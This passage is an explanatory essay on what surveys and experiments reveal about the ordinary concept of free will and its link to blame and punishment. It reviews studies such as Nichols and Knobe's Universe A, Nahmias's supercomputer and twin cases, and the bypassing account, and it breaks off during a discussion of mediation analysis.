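# What judgments of free will, blame and punishment show about the ordinary concept of free will

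## How judgments about free will could count as evidence

Free will is a kind of control over one's actions, and most philosophers think that a person needs it in order to deserve blame for what she does. Accounts of this control usually mention the freedom to do otherwise and the power to determine one's own choices. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Free Will* (2002) finds that early modern philosophers widely agreed on both. Philosophers have long asked whether anyone has such control and whether the laws of nature leave room for it. In the early 2000s some began to use surveys and experiments to study what people without philosophical training require of an act before they call it free, and whether they blame and punish on that basis.

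If a shop clerk, alone in the store, takes two hundred dollars from the till and goes home with it, most people would say that she did this of her own free will, that she is to blame and that some punishment would be fair. If she takes the same money because a robber is holding a gun to her head, few people would say that she acted of her own free will, and hardly anyone would blame or punish her.

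Other judgments about the clerk at gunpoint do not change. She still took the money on purpose, knowing that it was not hers. *Mens rea* is the legal term for the guilty mental state that a crime requires, such as purpose, knowledge or recklessness. A court could find that the clerk acted with purpose and knowledge and still acquit her because she acted under duress. (The legal scholar Stephen Morse goes further and holds that free will as such is never at issue in criminal law.) So blame could disappear because she lost her free will, because she had no reasonable alternative to obeying the robber, or for some other reason.

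The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* quotes Moritz Schlick, who wrote in 1930 that freedom is the opposite of compulsion and gave the example of a man forced to act "at the point of a gun". Schlick inferred that people can be free even if every act has causes that make it inevitable, since such causes do not in general force people to act against their wishes. The usual objection is that people who act on desires implanted by brainwashing also do as they choose, without anyone threatening them, yet their freedom is still in doubt.

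### The terms

Determinism is the thesis that the past and the laws of nature together fix everything that happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arguments for Incompatibilism* (2003) gives a stricter wording: a complete description of the world at any time, together with a complete statement of the laws, entails a complete description of the world at any other time. Let $P$ describe the world a million years ago, let $L$ state the laws, and let $A$ say that the clerk takes the money. If determinism is true and she does take it, then

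$$\Box\,(P \wedge L \rightarrow A),$$

which means that $P$ and $L$ could not both be true and $A$ false. It does not follow that anyone could have predicted the theft, or that the clerk would have taken the money whatever she decided. Her decision may be the very means by which the past leads to the theft.

Compatibilism is the view that free will and moral responsibility can exist if determinism is true, and incompatibilism is the view that they cannot. Both are claims about what is possible, so a person can hold either without an opinion on whether determinism is true. The best-known case for incompatibilism is Peter van Inwagen's Consequence Argument. He argues that if determinism is true, our acts are consequences of the laws of nature and the remote past, and since neither of these is up to us, our acts are not up to us. David Lewis replied that the argument conflates different senses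 in which the laws are not up to us.

Libertarian free will (unrelated to the political doctrine) is a power of choice that exists only if determinism is false. Chance alone is not enough. The gap in the causal chain must occur at the right place in the agent, and some libertarians add that the agent herself, rather than any event inside her, must cause the choice.

A person is morally responsible for an act when she is related to it in a way that makes praise or blame appropriate. Causing harm is not enough, since a toddler can start a fire without being morally responsible for it. Moral responsibility is usually thought to require free will, but the definitions do not entail this. Someone might think that people have free will but are never responsible, or that they are responsible despite lacking free will.

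### An argument in four steps

The robber's gun excuses one clerk. A much more sweeping argument would excuse the other one too:

1. Blame and punishment depend on attributions of free will, that is, on judgments that a particular agent did a particular act freely.
2. The concept that people apply in those judgments requires something that determinism, or science more generally, rules out.
3. That thing does not exist.
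4. So the practice of blame and punishment rests on a mistake.

Anyone who accepts steps (2) and (3) holds an *error theory of free will*, on which the ordinary concept applies to no one and all attributions of it are false, including the one about the thieving clerk. Nahmias, Morris and colleagues (2006), in *Is Incompatibilism Intuitive?*, use "error theory" differently, for explanations of why people sometimes give incompatibilist answers although their concept does not commit them to incompatibilism. Such an explanation attributes these answers to bias or misunderstanding and gives them no weight. *Explaining-away account* is a safer name for it, because it could be correct even if people have free will.

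Step (1) can be read morally, as saying that blame is fair only if the act was free, or psychologically, as saying that people blame because they judge the act free and would stop blaming if they stopped judging it free. Experiments bear on the psychological reading if they vary whether the agent seems free, hold fixed anything else that might affect blame, such as what the agent knew and intended, and measure whether blame changes. Researchers should assign participants to the different versions at random. Otherwise, as Sytsma, Reuter and Willemsen (2026) explain in *Experimental Philosophy*, the groups may differ in ways that nobody measured. Researchers can also test whether blame affects judgments of free will by making the deed worse, keeping the agent's circumstances the same, and seeing whether people attribute more free will. If they do, judgments of free will depend partly on blame.

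An experiment in Shepherd's (2014) *Consciousness, free will, and moral responsibility* illustrates why this is harder than it sounds. Shepherd gave 166 adults one of four versions of a short story in which Jim punches Larry. A neurological defect leaves Jim with no conscious awareness of one side of his visual field, though his brain still processes what is there. The versions varied whether Larry stood on the side Jim consciously saw and whether Jim was violent or peace-loving. Participants rated from 1 to 6 whether Jim punched Larry "of his own free will". When Jim consciously saw Larry, the mean ratings were 5.64 for the violent Jim and 5.06 for the peace-loving one. When he did not, they were 4.17 and 4.21. Ratings of moral responsibility closely followed the ratings of free will, as step (1) would lead us to expect. But so did ratings of whether Jim acted intentionally, whether he decided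 to punch Larry and whether he could have decided not to. Because all five ratings moved together, the result fits equally well the idea that judgments about intention and decision produce the blame, while judgments about free will merely vary along with them. Some participants also misunderstood the story. Of the 99 who read that Jim had no conscious sight of Larry, 40 still said that Jim was aware of punching him.

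The obvious test of step (2) is to describe a deterministic world and ask about the people in it. The philosopher Robert Kane asserts that most ordinary people are "natural incompatibilists", and Nahmias and colleagues derive a prediction from this: faced with a deterministic scenario, most people will judge that the agents in it do not act of their own free will and are not morally responsible. If the prediction fails, step (2) loses its most direct support, but it could still be true. As Nahmias and colleagues point out, people may think of freedom as the ability to do otherwise in exactly the same conditions, which conflicts with determinism, and fail to notice the conflict when they read the story. That too is a claim about what people think, and it needs its own evidence. Step (2) also covers threats to free will other than determinism. If people thought that a free act must result from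 a conscious decision, a finding in neuroscience could threaten free will even if the world were not deterministic.

Surveys have no bearing on step (3). Whether the laws of nature are deterministic is an open question in physics. Philosophers once took determinism to be the working hypothesis of science. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this no longer seems plausible, though it remains controversial whether quantum physics has refuted determinism. Discovering chance in nature would not refute step (3) either, if what people want is an agent who causes her choices without anything causing her to do so. Some philosophers, including Galen Strawson, argue that free will is impossible for creatures like us under any laws at all, in which case physics would have no bearing on step (3) either.

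### Three things that studies measure

Researchers who write about "belief in free will" may have measured any of three things. An *attribution of free will* is a judgment about one agent and one act, like the rating of Jim's punch. *General belief in free will* is the belief that human beings have free will. Psychologists usually measure it with a questionnaire scale, on which participants agree or disagree with statements about people in general. The third is a judgment about whether determinism excludes freedom. Researchers typically describe a deterministic universe and ask participants whether anyone in it could act freely or be responsible.

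The clerk example shows why these need separate treatment. Someone who hears both versions of her story within a minute will excuse her in one and blame her in the other. Their general belief in free will has not changed in that time, so it cannot explain the difference. A strong general belief also doesn't settle whether determinism would matter, since two people can be equally sure that people are free but disagree about whether determinism would destroy that freedom.

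Rejecting determinism does not show whether a person is a compatibilist, because someone can believe that determinism is false but that free will would be possible even if it were true. *Experimental philosophy and the problem of free will* (2011), a review in *Science*, reports that people in diverse cultures reject determinism but give conflicting answers about whether it would undermine moral responsibility. They tend to say that it would when asked in the abstract, and that it would not when asked about a concrete case of wrongdoing.

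Many studies also ask about moral responsibility and draw conclusions about free will, assuming that the two judgments go together. Sytsma and colleagues describe this as the usual assumption and cite Figdor and Phelan, who question it. The four-step argument would be circular if it relied on this assumption, because step (1) is the claim that free will and blame are connected.

### Why ordinary usage matters

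The best-known defence of studying ordinary concepts comes from Frank Jackson's book *From Metaphysics to Ethics* (1998). A philosopher who wants to show that a purely physical world can contain free acts first has to know when an act counts as free. According to Yablo's *Red, Bitter, Best*, Jackson takes the topic to be "free action according to our ordinary conception". Jackson says we may use words as we like, but if we wish to address other people's concerns, "we had better mean what they mean". He wrote this about moral words and made the same point about free action. We can find out what people mean by collecting their judgments about possible cases, because these reveal the theory that guides a person's use of the word.

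Jackson favours "serious opinion polls" where necessary, but thinks that philosophers often know that their own judgments are typical. Stich and Weinberg (2001), in *Jackson's Empirical Assumptions*, find this hard to believe. The polls Jackson has in mind take place in class, among students who chose philosophy at elite universities and in front of a teacher who expects a certain answer. The students often vote by a show of hands, which discourages dissent. Jackson's assumption is especially doubtful for free will, because compatibilists and incompatibilists each report that common sense is on their side.

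Stich and Weinberg also doubt that every such judgment comes from a theory. People may instead store descriptions of particular cases and compare a new case with the ones that recent experience has brought to mind. If people classify acts as free in that way, the same person could judge a theft in a deterministic world to be free on Monday and unfree on Thursday. Step (2) is about what the concept "requires", but there might then be no single requirement to find.

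A philosopher who ignores ordinary usage risks changing the subject. Eddy Nahmias and Dylan Murray, whom Shepherd quotes, warn that such theorizing "risks being an academic exercise about some other, technical conception". Weigel (2009), in *Experimental Philosophy Is Here to Stay*, notes that philosophers of free will repeatedly say they want the concept behind ordinary claims about moral responsibility. If so, their statements about it can be tested. The four-step argument depends on using the ordinary concept more than most arguments do, because its conclusion is about an actual practice. If only philosophers use the concept in step (2), its failure to apply to anyone would have no bearing on the shopkeeper who blames the clerk.

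Ordinary judgments about free will also bear on who has the burden of proof. Incompatibilists have often treated their view as the starting point and asked compatibilists to explain the conflict away. Nahmias and colleagues think that incompatibilists have the burden, unless most people really do believe incompatibilism. Incompatibilism is a claim of impossibility, and anyone who claims that two things cannot exist together should give a reason when this is not obvious. Incompatibilism also sets more conditions for free will. Nahmias and colleagues imagine two philosophers, Hal and Dave, who disagree about what an action is. Hal says that it is an event that beliefs and desires cause in the right way. Dave agrees, but adds that these beliefs and desires must not be identical to anything physical. More has to be true for there to be actions on Dave's account, so he needs to justify the extra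 condition, as does anyone who says that a free act requires a break in causation. A compatibilist who found that most people disagreed with her could propose a less demanding concept that is easier to defend, but it is hard to see why anyone should revise a concept to make it *more* demanding than its users do.

A sceptic who concludes that nobody is free needs the demanding concept as much as a libertarian does, so step (2) carries the same burden. But Nahmias and colleagues grant that requiring less of the world does not make a theory true. They claim only that agreement with common judgments gives a theory an advantage, which other considerations could outweigh.

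The standard objection to all such research is that it shows what people think free will is, when philosophers want to know what it really is. Turner illustrates the objection in *Experimental Philosophy, Conceptual Analysis, and Metasemantics* with the point that nobody would test special relativity by asking the public about simultaneity. One reply is that philosophers who appeal to their own judgments about cases cannot fairly object. Turner finds that unsatisfying and offers a better reply. What free will is depends on what our concept of free will picks out, and that depends partly on how people use the concept and partly on what the world contains. Usage is therefore evidence, but not all of it, and people can be wrong about what free will is. The objection also has less force against the four-step argument than against philosophy in general. On the argument's psychological reading,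 step (1) is a claim about what people do and step (2) is at least partly a claim about what they think, so public opinion is the right thing to study there.

### What four views predict

Four views of the link between free will and blame differ over these steps. On the first view, blame and punishment presuppose a freedom that people lack, and the argument succeeds. On the second, blame depends on free will, but step (2) fails because the ordinary concept of free will is compatible with determinism. On the third, step (1) is false because people blame on the basis of choice and intention and don't need to make a judgment about free will. On the fourth, step (1) gets the order backwards, because people attribute free will when they already want to blame.

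| View | Attributions to a particular agent | A deterministic story that people have understood | General belief in free will |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blame presupposes a freedom people lack | Blame rises and falls with attributions of free will | Most people withdraw both freedom and blame | Weaker belief reduces support for deserved punishment |
| The ordinary concept is compatible with determinism | Blame rises and falls with attributions of free will, and compulsion lowers both | Most people still attribute freedom and blame | Weaker belief changes little, unless people also conclude that their choices have no effects |
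| People blame on the basis of choice and intention | Blame follows choice and intention; judgments of free will add little | Blame persists if the agent still seems to choose | Weaker belief changes little |
| People attribute free will in order to blame | A worse deed brings more attributions of free will in the same circumstances | A repugnant crime brings more attributions than a neutral act | Belief rises when people want to punish |

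## The view that blame and punishment presuppose a freedom people lack

Greene and Cohen (2004), in *For the law, neuroscience changes nothing and everything*, apply something close to the four-step argument to criminal law. They think that legal doctrine, as written, can accommodate anything scientists discover about the brain, but that neuroscience may undermine public support for the doctrine, because this support comes from a belief in libertarian free will.

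Punishment has two standard justifications. Consequentialists justify it by its future benefits, such as deterring crime and confining dangerous people. Retributivists justify it on the grounds that wrongdoers deserve it. Greene and Cohen think that common sense is largely retributivist. It seems wrong to execute people for double parking, even if that would end it. Deterrence works whether or not anyone has free will, but they argue that desert requires it. So they accept step (1) only for deserved punishment. If the argument succeeds, courts could still punish people for the sake of the consequences.

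To be responsible under the law's official doctrine, a defendant needs only a general capacity for rational choice, which is the ability to act in ways that serve his desires in light of his beliefs. People could have this capacity in a deterministic world, so the doctrine is compatibilist. Morse infers that a scientific explanation of a crime does not in itself excuse it, since every act has causes. He calls the belief that it does "the fundamental psycholegal error". Greene and Cohen agree that this belief is a mistake about the law, but they think people make it because they care about something other than rationality. On their view, people want to know whether it was really *him* who committed the crime, or his genes, his upbringing or his brain.

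Even experts seem to think this way. Laurence Steinberg and Elizabeth Scott argued that adolescents are not rational enough to face the death penalty. Evidence about adolescents' behavior would be enough to support this, yet they also appealed to differences in adolescents' brains. Greene and Cohen suspect an underlying intuition that if the brain caused the crime, the adolescent did not. That intuition would make sense if the mind were separate from the brain and could act on it. But the example is weak evidence about how people view determinism. Someone who excuses a killer because of his brain may do so because the cause is physical, and might still blame him if earlier thoughts and feelings had made the killing inevitable.

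Greene and Cohen's main argument is a thought experiment. Scientists choose the genes, mother, teachers and friends of a man called Mr Puppet so that he will become a criminal. He murders someone during a drug deal. He is as rational as other murderers, so the law would hold him fully responsible. Greene and Cohen find this unfair, because forces beyond his control made him what he is. But genes and environment shape every other criminal too, and Greene and Cohen do not see why it should matter whether somebody arranged these influences on purpose. They conclude that nobody is any freer than Mr Puppet.

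Greene and Cohen expect compatibilists such as Daniel Dennett to object that the story misleads our intuitions. They reply that the more we learn about Mr Puppet's life, the less responsible he seems, but they do not report asking anyone else about him. Readers may pity him because other people controlled his life, in which case they need not pity a criminal whom nobody designed. One could also argue in reverse that if ordinary murderers are responsible and Mr Puppet is no different from them, he is responsible too.

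Greene and Cohen suggest that people believe in libertarian free will because the mind has one system for understanding physical objects and another for understanding agents, and the second treats minds as uncaused causes. They cite a short film by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel in which a big triangle bumps into a little circle, and viewers can't help seeing a bully and a victim. The film shows how readily people see intentions, but not that they see those intentions as uncaused. Greene and Cohen describe their view as an "empirical prediction" that more people will find current practices of punishment unjust as neuroscience makes the mechanics of decisions vivid. It is easier to test whether people's present judgments are incompatibilist.

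### Universe A

In *Moral Responsibility and Determinism*, Nichols and Knobe (2007) ran such a test with undergraduates at the University of Utah. They avoided technical terms such as "laws of nature" and described two imaginary universes. In Universe A, "everything that happens is completely caused by whatever happened before it", from the beginning of the universe to the present. One day John decides to have French fries at lunch. Earlier events completely caused this decision, so if everything had been the same up to that moment, "it had to happen that John would decide to have French Fries". Universe B is similar except for human decisions. Mary also decides to have French fries, but with exactly the same past she could have decided on something else.

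Over 90% of participants thought that Universe B was more like our own. This fits an earlier study by Nichols, who asked children and adults whether an event had to occur, given everything that came before it. They were more likely to say that a pot of water had to come to a boil than that a girl had to steal a candy bar. So Greene and Cohen seem to be right that people think of choices as undetermined.

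Nichols and Knobe then divided the participants at random. One group was asked, in the abstract, whether a person in Universe A can be "fully morally responsible for their actions", and 86% said no. Another group read about Bill, who lives in Universe A and is attracted to his secretary. He thinks he can be with her only if his wife and three children are dead, so he rigs their house to burn down with them inside while he is away on business. Of this group, 72% said that Bill was fully morally responsible.

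The story about Bill may have been so long that readers forgot which universe he lived in, so Nichols and Knobe wrote a one-sentence version in which he stabs his family to death. Half of the participants said he could be fully morally responsible, far more than the 14% who had said yes to the abstract question, although the comparison involved only 41 people. Nichols and Knobe found the same pattern with a story about a genetic condition that makes people do horrible things and that a cheap pill now counteracts. Participants rated people who had the condition before the pill existed as less responsible than one such man who had killed his family.

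The 86% is the most direct evidence for step (2), but it has two limitations. Nichols and Knobe asked about moral responsibility, not free will, because they regard "free will" as a philosophers' term that is hard to interpret in ordinary people's answers. They also asked about *full* responsibility, so a participant could say no and still think that people in Universe A deserve some blame.

### Why the argument needs a claim about emotion

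The abstract answers support Kane's view that ordinary people are natural incompatibilists, but the answers about Bill count against it. A defender of the view has to explain why most people blame Bill if their concept of free will implies that he is not responsible.

Nichols and Knobe suggest that people might have an incompatibilist theory of responsibility but fail to apply it to the murders because the crime horrifies them. A good speaker of English can likewise garble a sentence when she is upset, even though she knows the grammar. Nichols and Knobe call this kind of failure a *performance error*. They cite an experiment in which Jennifer Lerner and colleagues showed some participants a video of a bully beating up a teenager and others a video of abstract figures. Those who saw the bully then held people in unrelated stories of negligence more responsible than the others did.

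But emotion could also be part of how people normally judge responsibility. Nichols and Knobe call this the *affective competence* model. Studies of people with impaired emotions, who sometimes give bizarre answers to moral questions, support it. If the model is correct, the answers about Bill reflect people's real criteria, and the abstract answers reflect a theory that has little influence when they blame someone.

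Unlike the abstract question, Bill's story is upsetting and about a particular person. To separate the effects of these two differences, Nichols and Knobe compared two stories about particular people. In one, Bill stalks and rapes a stranger, "as he has done many times in the past". In the other, Mark, also a repeat offender, cheats on his taxes. Each participant read about one of the men in one of the universes. The percentages they reported, shown below, are of participants who said that he could be fully morally responsible.

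| | Universe B (decisions undetermined) | Universe A (everything determined) |
|---|---|---|
| Bill rapes a stranger | 95% | 64% |
| Mark cheats on his taxes | 89% | 23% |

Determinism made a large difference to judgments of the tax cheat and a smaller one to judgments of the rapist. Nichols and Knobe think the performance-error account explains this well. On this account, people apply their theory of responsibility to the tax cheat and excuse him, but emotion partly prevents them from doing the same for the rapist. Defenders of the affective competence model would have to say that judgments about tax fraud don't engage people's normal way of assigning responsibility, which is odd for such an everyday offence.

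This account explains away compatibilist answers. If it is correct, the majorities who blame Bill are not evidence of a compatibilist concept, and natural incompatibilism is consistent with them. If it is wrong, we have only one majority for each side. Nichols and Knobe favour the account but say that "the jury is still out". They also find it plausible that people need emotion to judge responsibility at all, but that it can still distort their judgments. Similarly, someone judging whether a poem is moving has to rely on her feelings about the poem, but her feelings about the poet may mislead her if he is her best friend.

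The philosopher Scott Kimbrough uses the same example against them. We distrust the friend's verdict because affection for a poet has nothing to do with how moving a poem is, but being moved to tears by the poem itself is no sign of error. Participants have no personal connection with Bill, so any anger they feel is at what he did, and such anger normally accompanies blame. Kimbrough also points out that Nichols and Knobe never measured how strongly participants felt, and he doubts that a survey question about an imaginary stranger arouses much emotion.

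Kimbrough has another explanation for the difference between Bill and Mark, which is that we accept fewer excuses for worse deeds. In an example he borrows from J. L. Austin, "I didn't notice" excuses treading on a snail but not treading on a baby. "It had to happen" may likewise excuse tax fraud but not rape. An incompatibilist would object that if determinism excuses anyone, it should excuse everyone. That may be true, but it is a claim about how people *should* judge. If people do weigh excuses against the gravity of the offence, they are not misapplying their own criteria in their answers about Bill.

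### Answers from other countries

All of Nichols and Knobe's participants came from one American university. Sarkissian, Chatterjee and colleagues therefore put the abstract question to people in the United States, Hong Kong, India and Colombia (*Is Belief in Free Will a Cultural Universal?*, 2010). In all four places, most participants thought that our universe is not deterministic. Most also gave the incompatibilist answer about responsibility: 75% in the United States, 72% in India, 68% in Colombia and 63% in Hong Kong, according to a review of the experiments (Inarimori, Honma and Miyazono, *Do we have (in)compatibilist intuitions?*, 2024).

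These figures make it unlikely that the original 86% was peculiar to students in Utah. But compatibilist answers to concrete cases are also widespread, so the figures don't show that incompatibilism is people's only view. Hannikainen, Machery and colleagues (2019), in *For Whom Does Determinism Undermine Moral Responsibility?*, gave people in 20 countries a concrete case almost identical to Nichols and Knobe's, and participants tended to hold the wrongdoer responsible. Participants who scored higher on cognitive reflection, the tendency to think twice before answering, were more likely to see free will as incompatible with determinism. This gives natural incompatibilists some support, since it suggests that incompatibilism is more than a hasty reaction. But people may not use the view they reach by reflecting when they blame someone.

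Even if people everywhere agreed about responsibility in Universe A, they might not share a concept of free will. *The weirdness of belief in free will* compares the English expression *free will* with its counterparts in Lithuanian, Hindi, Chinese and Mongolian, and reports that only the Lithuanian one matches it.

### Testing the emotional explanation

If people hold Bill responsible because emotion distorts their judgment, people who feel less emotion should be more willing to excuse him. *Judgments about moral responsibility and determinism* (Cova, Bertoux and colleagues, 2012) tested this with ten patients with the behavioural variant of frontotemporal dementia, a disease that blunts emotion early on. It compared these patients with eight healthy people and eight patients with mild Alzheimer's disease, which does not impair emotion in the same way.

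The researchers first shortened Nichols and Knobe's stories, translated them into French and tried them on 20 people in Paris. Participants rated whether the agent was responsible, deserved blame and deserved punishment, each on a scale from 1 to 7. The average was 6.2 among those who read the murder story first and 3.8 among those who read the tax story first, so the short versions still produced the original difference.

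Everyone in the main study read the murder story and then a story by Nahmias and colleagues, in which a supercomputer predicts a bank robbery from the laws of nature and the state of the world before the robber's birth. Nobody in any group rated the murderer's responsibility or blameworthiness below the middle of the scale. The patients with frontotemporal dementia gave him an average of 6.3 for blame, while both other groups gave him 7.0. The patients' combined ratings of the bank robber were 6.1, slightly higher than the healthy participants' 5.8. Cova and colleagues conclude that emotion plays a relatively small part and that researchers should abandon the performance-error account.

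With only 26 participants, the study could easily have missed a modest difference between the groups. The patients' high ratings are more informative than the lack of a difference, because they show that people whose emotions have faded still blame a murderer in a deterministic world. But the patients did not read the tax story or answer the abstract question, so we don't know whether they, unlike other people, would treat Mark and Bill alike, as the performance-error account predicts. They had also been ill for only about three years on average, and may have been repeating a judgment about murderers that they formed before their emotions faded.

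Feltz and Cova (2014), in *Moral responsibility and free will*, combined 30 studies in which researchers had varied how emotional the story was. Nineteen were unpublished, which matters because studies that find no effect often stay unpublished, and leaving them out can make an effect look larger than it is. They found that judgments were "largely robust to emotional reactions", and Inarimori and colleagues describe the effect of emotion as relatively small. A small effect cannot account for most of the rise in the share who attributed responsibility in Universe A, from 14% for the abstract question to 72% for the family murder.

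Emotion may still matter for some people. *Extraversion and compatibilist intuitions* combines 25 studies with 2,811 participants and reports that extraverts give somewhat more compatibilist answers than introverts. The link was strongest for acts such as murder and close to zero for unemotional cases. But the unemotional cases included the bare question of whether free will is compatible with determinism, which is also more abstract than a case of murder. The difference could come from emotion or abstractness.

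### Whether it matters that the case is concrete

Walter Sinnott-Armstrong has proposed that abstract and concrete descriptions engage different psychological mechanisms. On this view, people hold Bill responsible because he is a particular man who did a particular thing, and they would do so even if the story stirred no emotion in them. Nichols and Knobe had considered a similar possibility, that judgments about particular people might come from a fast, unconscious process that registers whether the agent is human and knew what he was doing, but has no access to the judging person's beliefs about determinism. They compare this to the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines look unequal even to someone who knows they are the same length.

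This would explain why people attribute responsibility in deterministic stories that contain nothing upsetting. Cova and colleagues mention one that Nahmias and colleagues used, about a man who goes jogging, and argue that the performance-error account can't explain these attributions. But concreteness can't be the whole explanation either. Only 23% said that Mark, a particular man who cheats on his taxes, could be fully responsible in Universe A, not many more than gave that answer to the abstract question. The comparison between Mark and Bill in Universe A involved only 44 people, though, and Feltz and Cova's findings suggest that it exaggerates the effect of emotion. If the difference is real, Kimbrough's point about excuses could explain it without assuming that anyone was too angry to think clearly.

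The difference between abstract and concrete answers has held up much better than the emotional explanation for it. Inarimori and colleagues call the difference robust, and researchers have replicated it with both the original stories and modified ones. But without the emotional explanation, natural incompatibilists have lost their main reason for setting the concrete answers aside. Nahmias and Murray also challenge the abstract answers, arguing that many of them come from bypassing, the mistake of thinking that in a determined world people's decisions have no effect on what they do.

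It is therefore unclear which answer expresses the concept that people use when they blame someone. Nichols and Knobe mention a comparison with language on behalf of the affective competence model, and it favours the concrete answers. Linguists who want to know how people form sentences don't ask them to state the principles of syntax. Blame is nearly always directed at a particular person for a particular act, so what people think of Bill may be better evidence than what they think of Universe A in general. But people also use general principles to correct their judgments of particular cases. A mother may realize, for example, that she is excusing her son for something she would condemn in someone else's son. If people treat "nobody is responsible for what had to happen" as such a principle, it is part of their practice of blaming.

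Nichols and Knobe told 19 people that the usual answers to the two questions are inconsistent and asked which one they would keep. Ten chose the principle that nobody in Universe A can be responsible, and nine continued to hold Bill fully responsible for killing his family.

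## The view that ordinary judgments of free will are compatible with determinism

Natural compatibilists hold that most people without training in philosophy will call an act free, even in a deterministic world, if the person did it for her own reasons and nobody forced her. On this view, the clerk who steals from the till is to blame even if the state of the world a million years ago settled that she would steal. Natural compatibilists therefore reject step (2) of the argument.

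Nahmias, Morris and colleagues (2005) collected the first direct evidence for this view in *Surveying Freedom*. The four researchers were evenly split between compatibilists and incompatibilists. They had found that students took the word "determinism" to mean something like "the lack of free will", so they left it out and wrote the supercomputer story that Cova and colleagues later gave to their patients. In the story, a computer can deduce the whole future from the laws of nature and the present state of the world. Twenty years before Jeremy Hall is born, it deduces that he will rob Fidelity Bank at 6:00 pm on January 26, 2195, and he does.

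Most participants thought that such a computer was impossible, but Nahmias and colleagues told them to suppose that it existed. In one group, 76% said that Jeremy robbed the bank of his own free will. In another, 83% said that he was morally blameworthy. Other groups read that Jeremy saved a child from a burning building or went jogging, and 68% and 79% respectively said that he did so of his own free will. Anger at a crime can't explain those answers. Each participant answered only one question about Jeremy, so they weren't adjusting one answer to fit another. But each group had only about 20 students, all from Florida State University.

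Readers of Jeremy's story may notice the prediction but overlook the laws that make it possible, and people who believe that God foresees their acts may be used to reconciling prediction with freedom. Nahmias and colleagues therefore wrote a second story without a prediction. In an imaginary world, genes and environment completely cause everyone's beliefs and values. The selfish Jerksons adopt Fred, and the kindly Kindersons adopt his identical twin, Barney. Each twin later finds a wallet containing $1,000 and thinks over what to do. Because of their beliefs and values, Fred keeps the money and Barney returns it. If the families had swapped babies, Fred would have returned the wallet and Barney would have kept it.

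Again, 76% said that both twins acted of their own free will, but only 60% blamed Fred and 64% praised Barney. The 60% who blamed Fred were 21 of 35 people, a result that could easily happen by chance if opinion were evenly divided. In a later story by Nahmias and colleagues, a universe repeatedly starts over and always unfolds the same way, and each time Jill decides to steal a necklace. Of its readers, 66% said that she decided of her own free will and 77% said that it would be fair to blame her.

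These results contradict the prediction that Nahmias and colleagues drew from Kane's claim about natural incompatibilists. An incompatibilist can reply that participants did not see what determinism implies. Nahmias and colleagues answer that only a philosophical argument could show them this. Incompatibilists would then be talking people into a view that, according to Kane, compatibilists have to talk them out of.

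Nahmias and colleagues also mention a possibility that is harder to dismiss. People may want libertarian free will but settle for less when a story rules it out. The 76% result would then reflect what people will call free will when they have to settle, and their ordinary concept might still require more. Nahmias and colleagues claim only that most people do not express incompatibilist intuitions in these cases, not that people have compatibilist ones.

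### Prediction and manipulation

Some incompatibilists, including the philosopher Derk Pereboom, argue that determinism threatens freedom in the same way as secret manipulation. Greene and Cohen's story of Mr Puppet relies on a similar comparison. If ordinary people agreed, they would judge Jeremy as they judge someone whose brain a scientist controls. In pilot studies, Nahmias and colleagues described an agent whose brain someone had manipulated to make him deliberate and act in a certain way. Participants agreed almost unanimously that he was neither free nor responsible. Yet three quarters of those who read about Jeremy judged that he acted freely, even though his action had been perfectly predicted. People who judge this way can excuse Mr Puppet without excusing every other criminal.

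The pilot studies don't show which feature of manipulation removes freedom. It may be that another person is in control, or that the victim acts against his own values. Murray and Lombrozo (2017) point out that arguments from manipulation depend on the answer insofar as they rest on ordinary intuitions.

Cova's *A Defense of Natural Compatibilism* reports a study in which John, a neuroscientist, gets his aunt's neighbour to kill her so that he can inherit her money. In one version John takes control of the neighbour's body, in another he gives the neighbour an irresistible urge to kill, and in a third he offers the neighbour money that he desperately needs. Participants rated the neighbour's responsibility from −3 to 3. When the neighbour was the aunt's friend, the averages were −2.38 for control of his body, −1.94 for the urge and 2.21 for the money. The urge works through the neighbour's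 own mind, but participants still rated his responsibility very low. So it isn't enough for responsibility that the agent's own desire causes the act. Natural compatibilists have to explain why the origin of a desire matters here but not in a deterministic world, and the obvious explanation is that the urge is foreign to the neighbour in a way that Fred's greed isn't to Fred.

People also respond differently to different kinds of deterministic explanation. Cova describes an experiment in which Nahmias invented a planet, Erta, where scientists have discovered what completely causes the inhabitants' decisions. In one version the causes are thoughts, desires and plans, which are completely caused by earlier events. In the other they are neural processes, which also have earlier causes. With psychological causes, 72% of participants said that Ertans could act of their own free will and 77% that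 they deserved credit or blame. With neural causes, the figures were 18% and 19%. This gap strengthens the suspicion that people's responses to Greene and Cohen's example of adolescents' brains reflect unease about physical causes, not about determinism.

### The difference between a caused decision and a useless one

Nahmias's explanation is that people who read about neurons think the neurons cause everything the Ertans do and the Ertans' thoughts cause none of it, which is called bypassing. Murray and Nahmias (2012) argue in *Explaining Away Incompatibilist Intuitions* that bypassing also accounts for many of the incompatibilist answers about Universe A.

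Suppose that Jill steals the necklace in a deterministic world. Earlier events lead her to want it, wanting it leads her to decide to take it, and her decision moves her hand. Her decision was caused, but it still made a difference, because if she had decided to leave the necklace, it would have stayed where it was. Her decision would make no difference only if she would end up stealing the necklace whatever she decided. Oedipus is in something like that position, and Nahmias uses him to illustrate fatalism in the 3:16 AM interview *questioning willusionism*. Determinism does not imply fatalism, which is the idea that certain things will happen whatever anyone does to avoid them.

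According to Murray and Nahmias, people who read that everything is "completely caused" and "had to happen" wrongly infer that what a person thinks, wants and decides has no effect on what she does. They therefore conclude that nobody in such a world can be responsible. Compatibilists agree that people whose decisions have no effect are not free, so these participants' answers are not about determinism and are not evidence of an incompatibilist concept. The account is also meant to explain why people judge Bill differently from how they judge people in Universe A in general. Bill kills his family *because* he wants to be with his secretary, so readers can see his desire having an effect.

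To test this, Murray and Nahmias gave each participant one of four stories: an abstract or concrete version of Universe A, or an abstract or concrete version of the universe that keeps starting over. Participants rated seven statements from 1 to 6. Three were about whether people there could be fully responsible, have free will and deserve blame. The other four measured bypassing, the idea that people's decisions, wants and beliefs have no effect on what they end up doing and that people have no control over what they do. Inarimori and colleagues explain that an average above 3.5 on these four counted as a bypassing judgment. The two sets of ratings had a correlation of −0.73, which means that participants who agreed with the bypassing statements were much less likely to attribute responsibility. Bypassing judgments were also more common after the abstract stories.

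### What the mediation analysis can establish

A correlation does not show which judgment came first. Murray and Nahmias therefore used mediation analysis, a statistical method for testing whether one variable affects another by way of a third. Let $X$ be which of the two abstract stories a participant read, $M$ her bypassing score and $Y$ her responsibility score. Leaving out constants and random error, the method estimates

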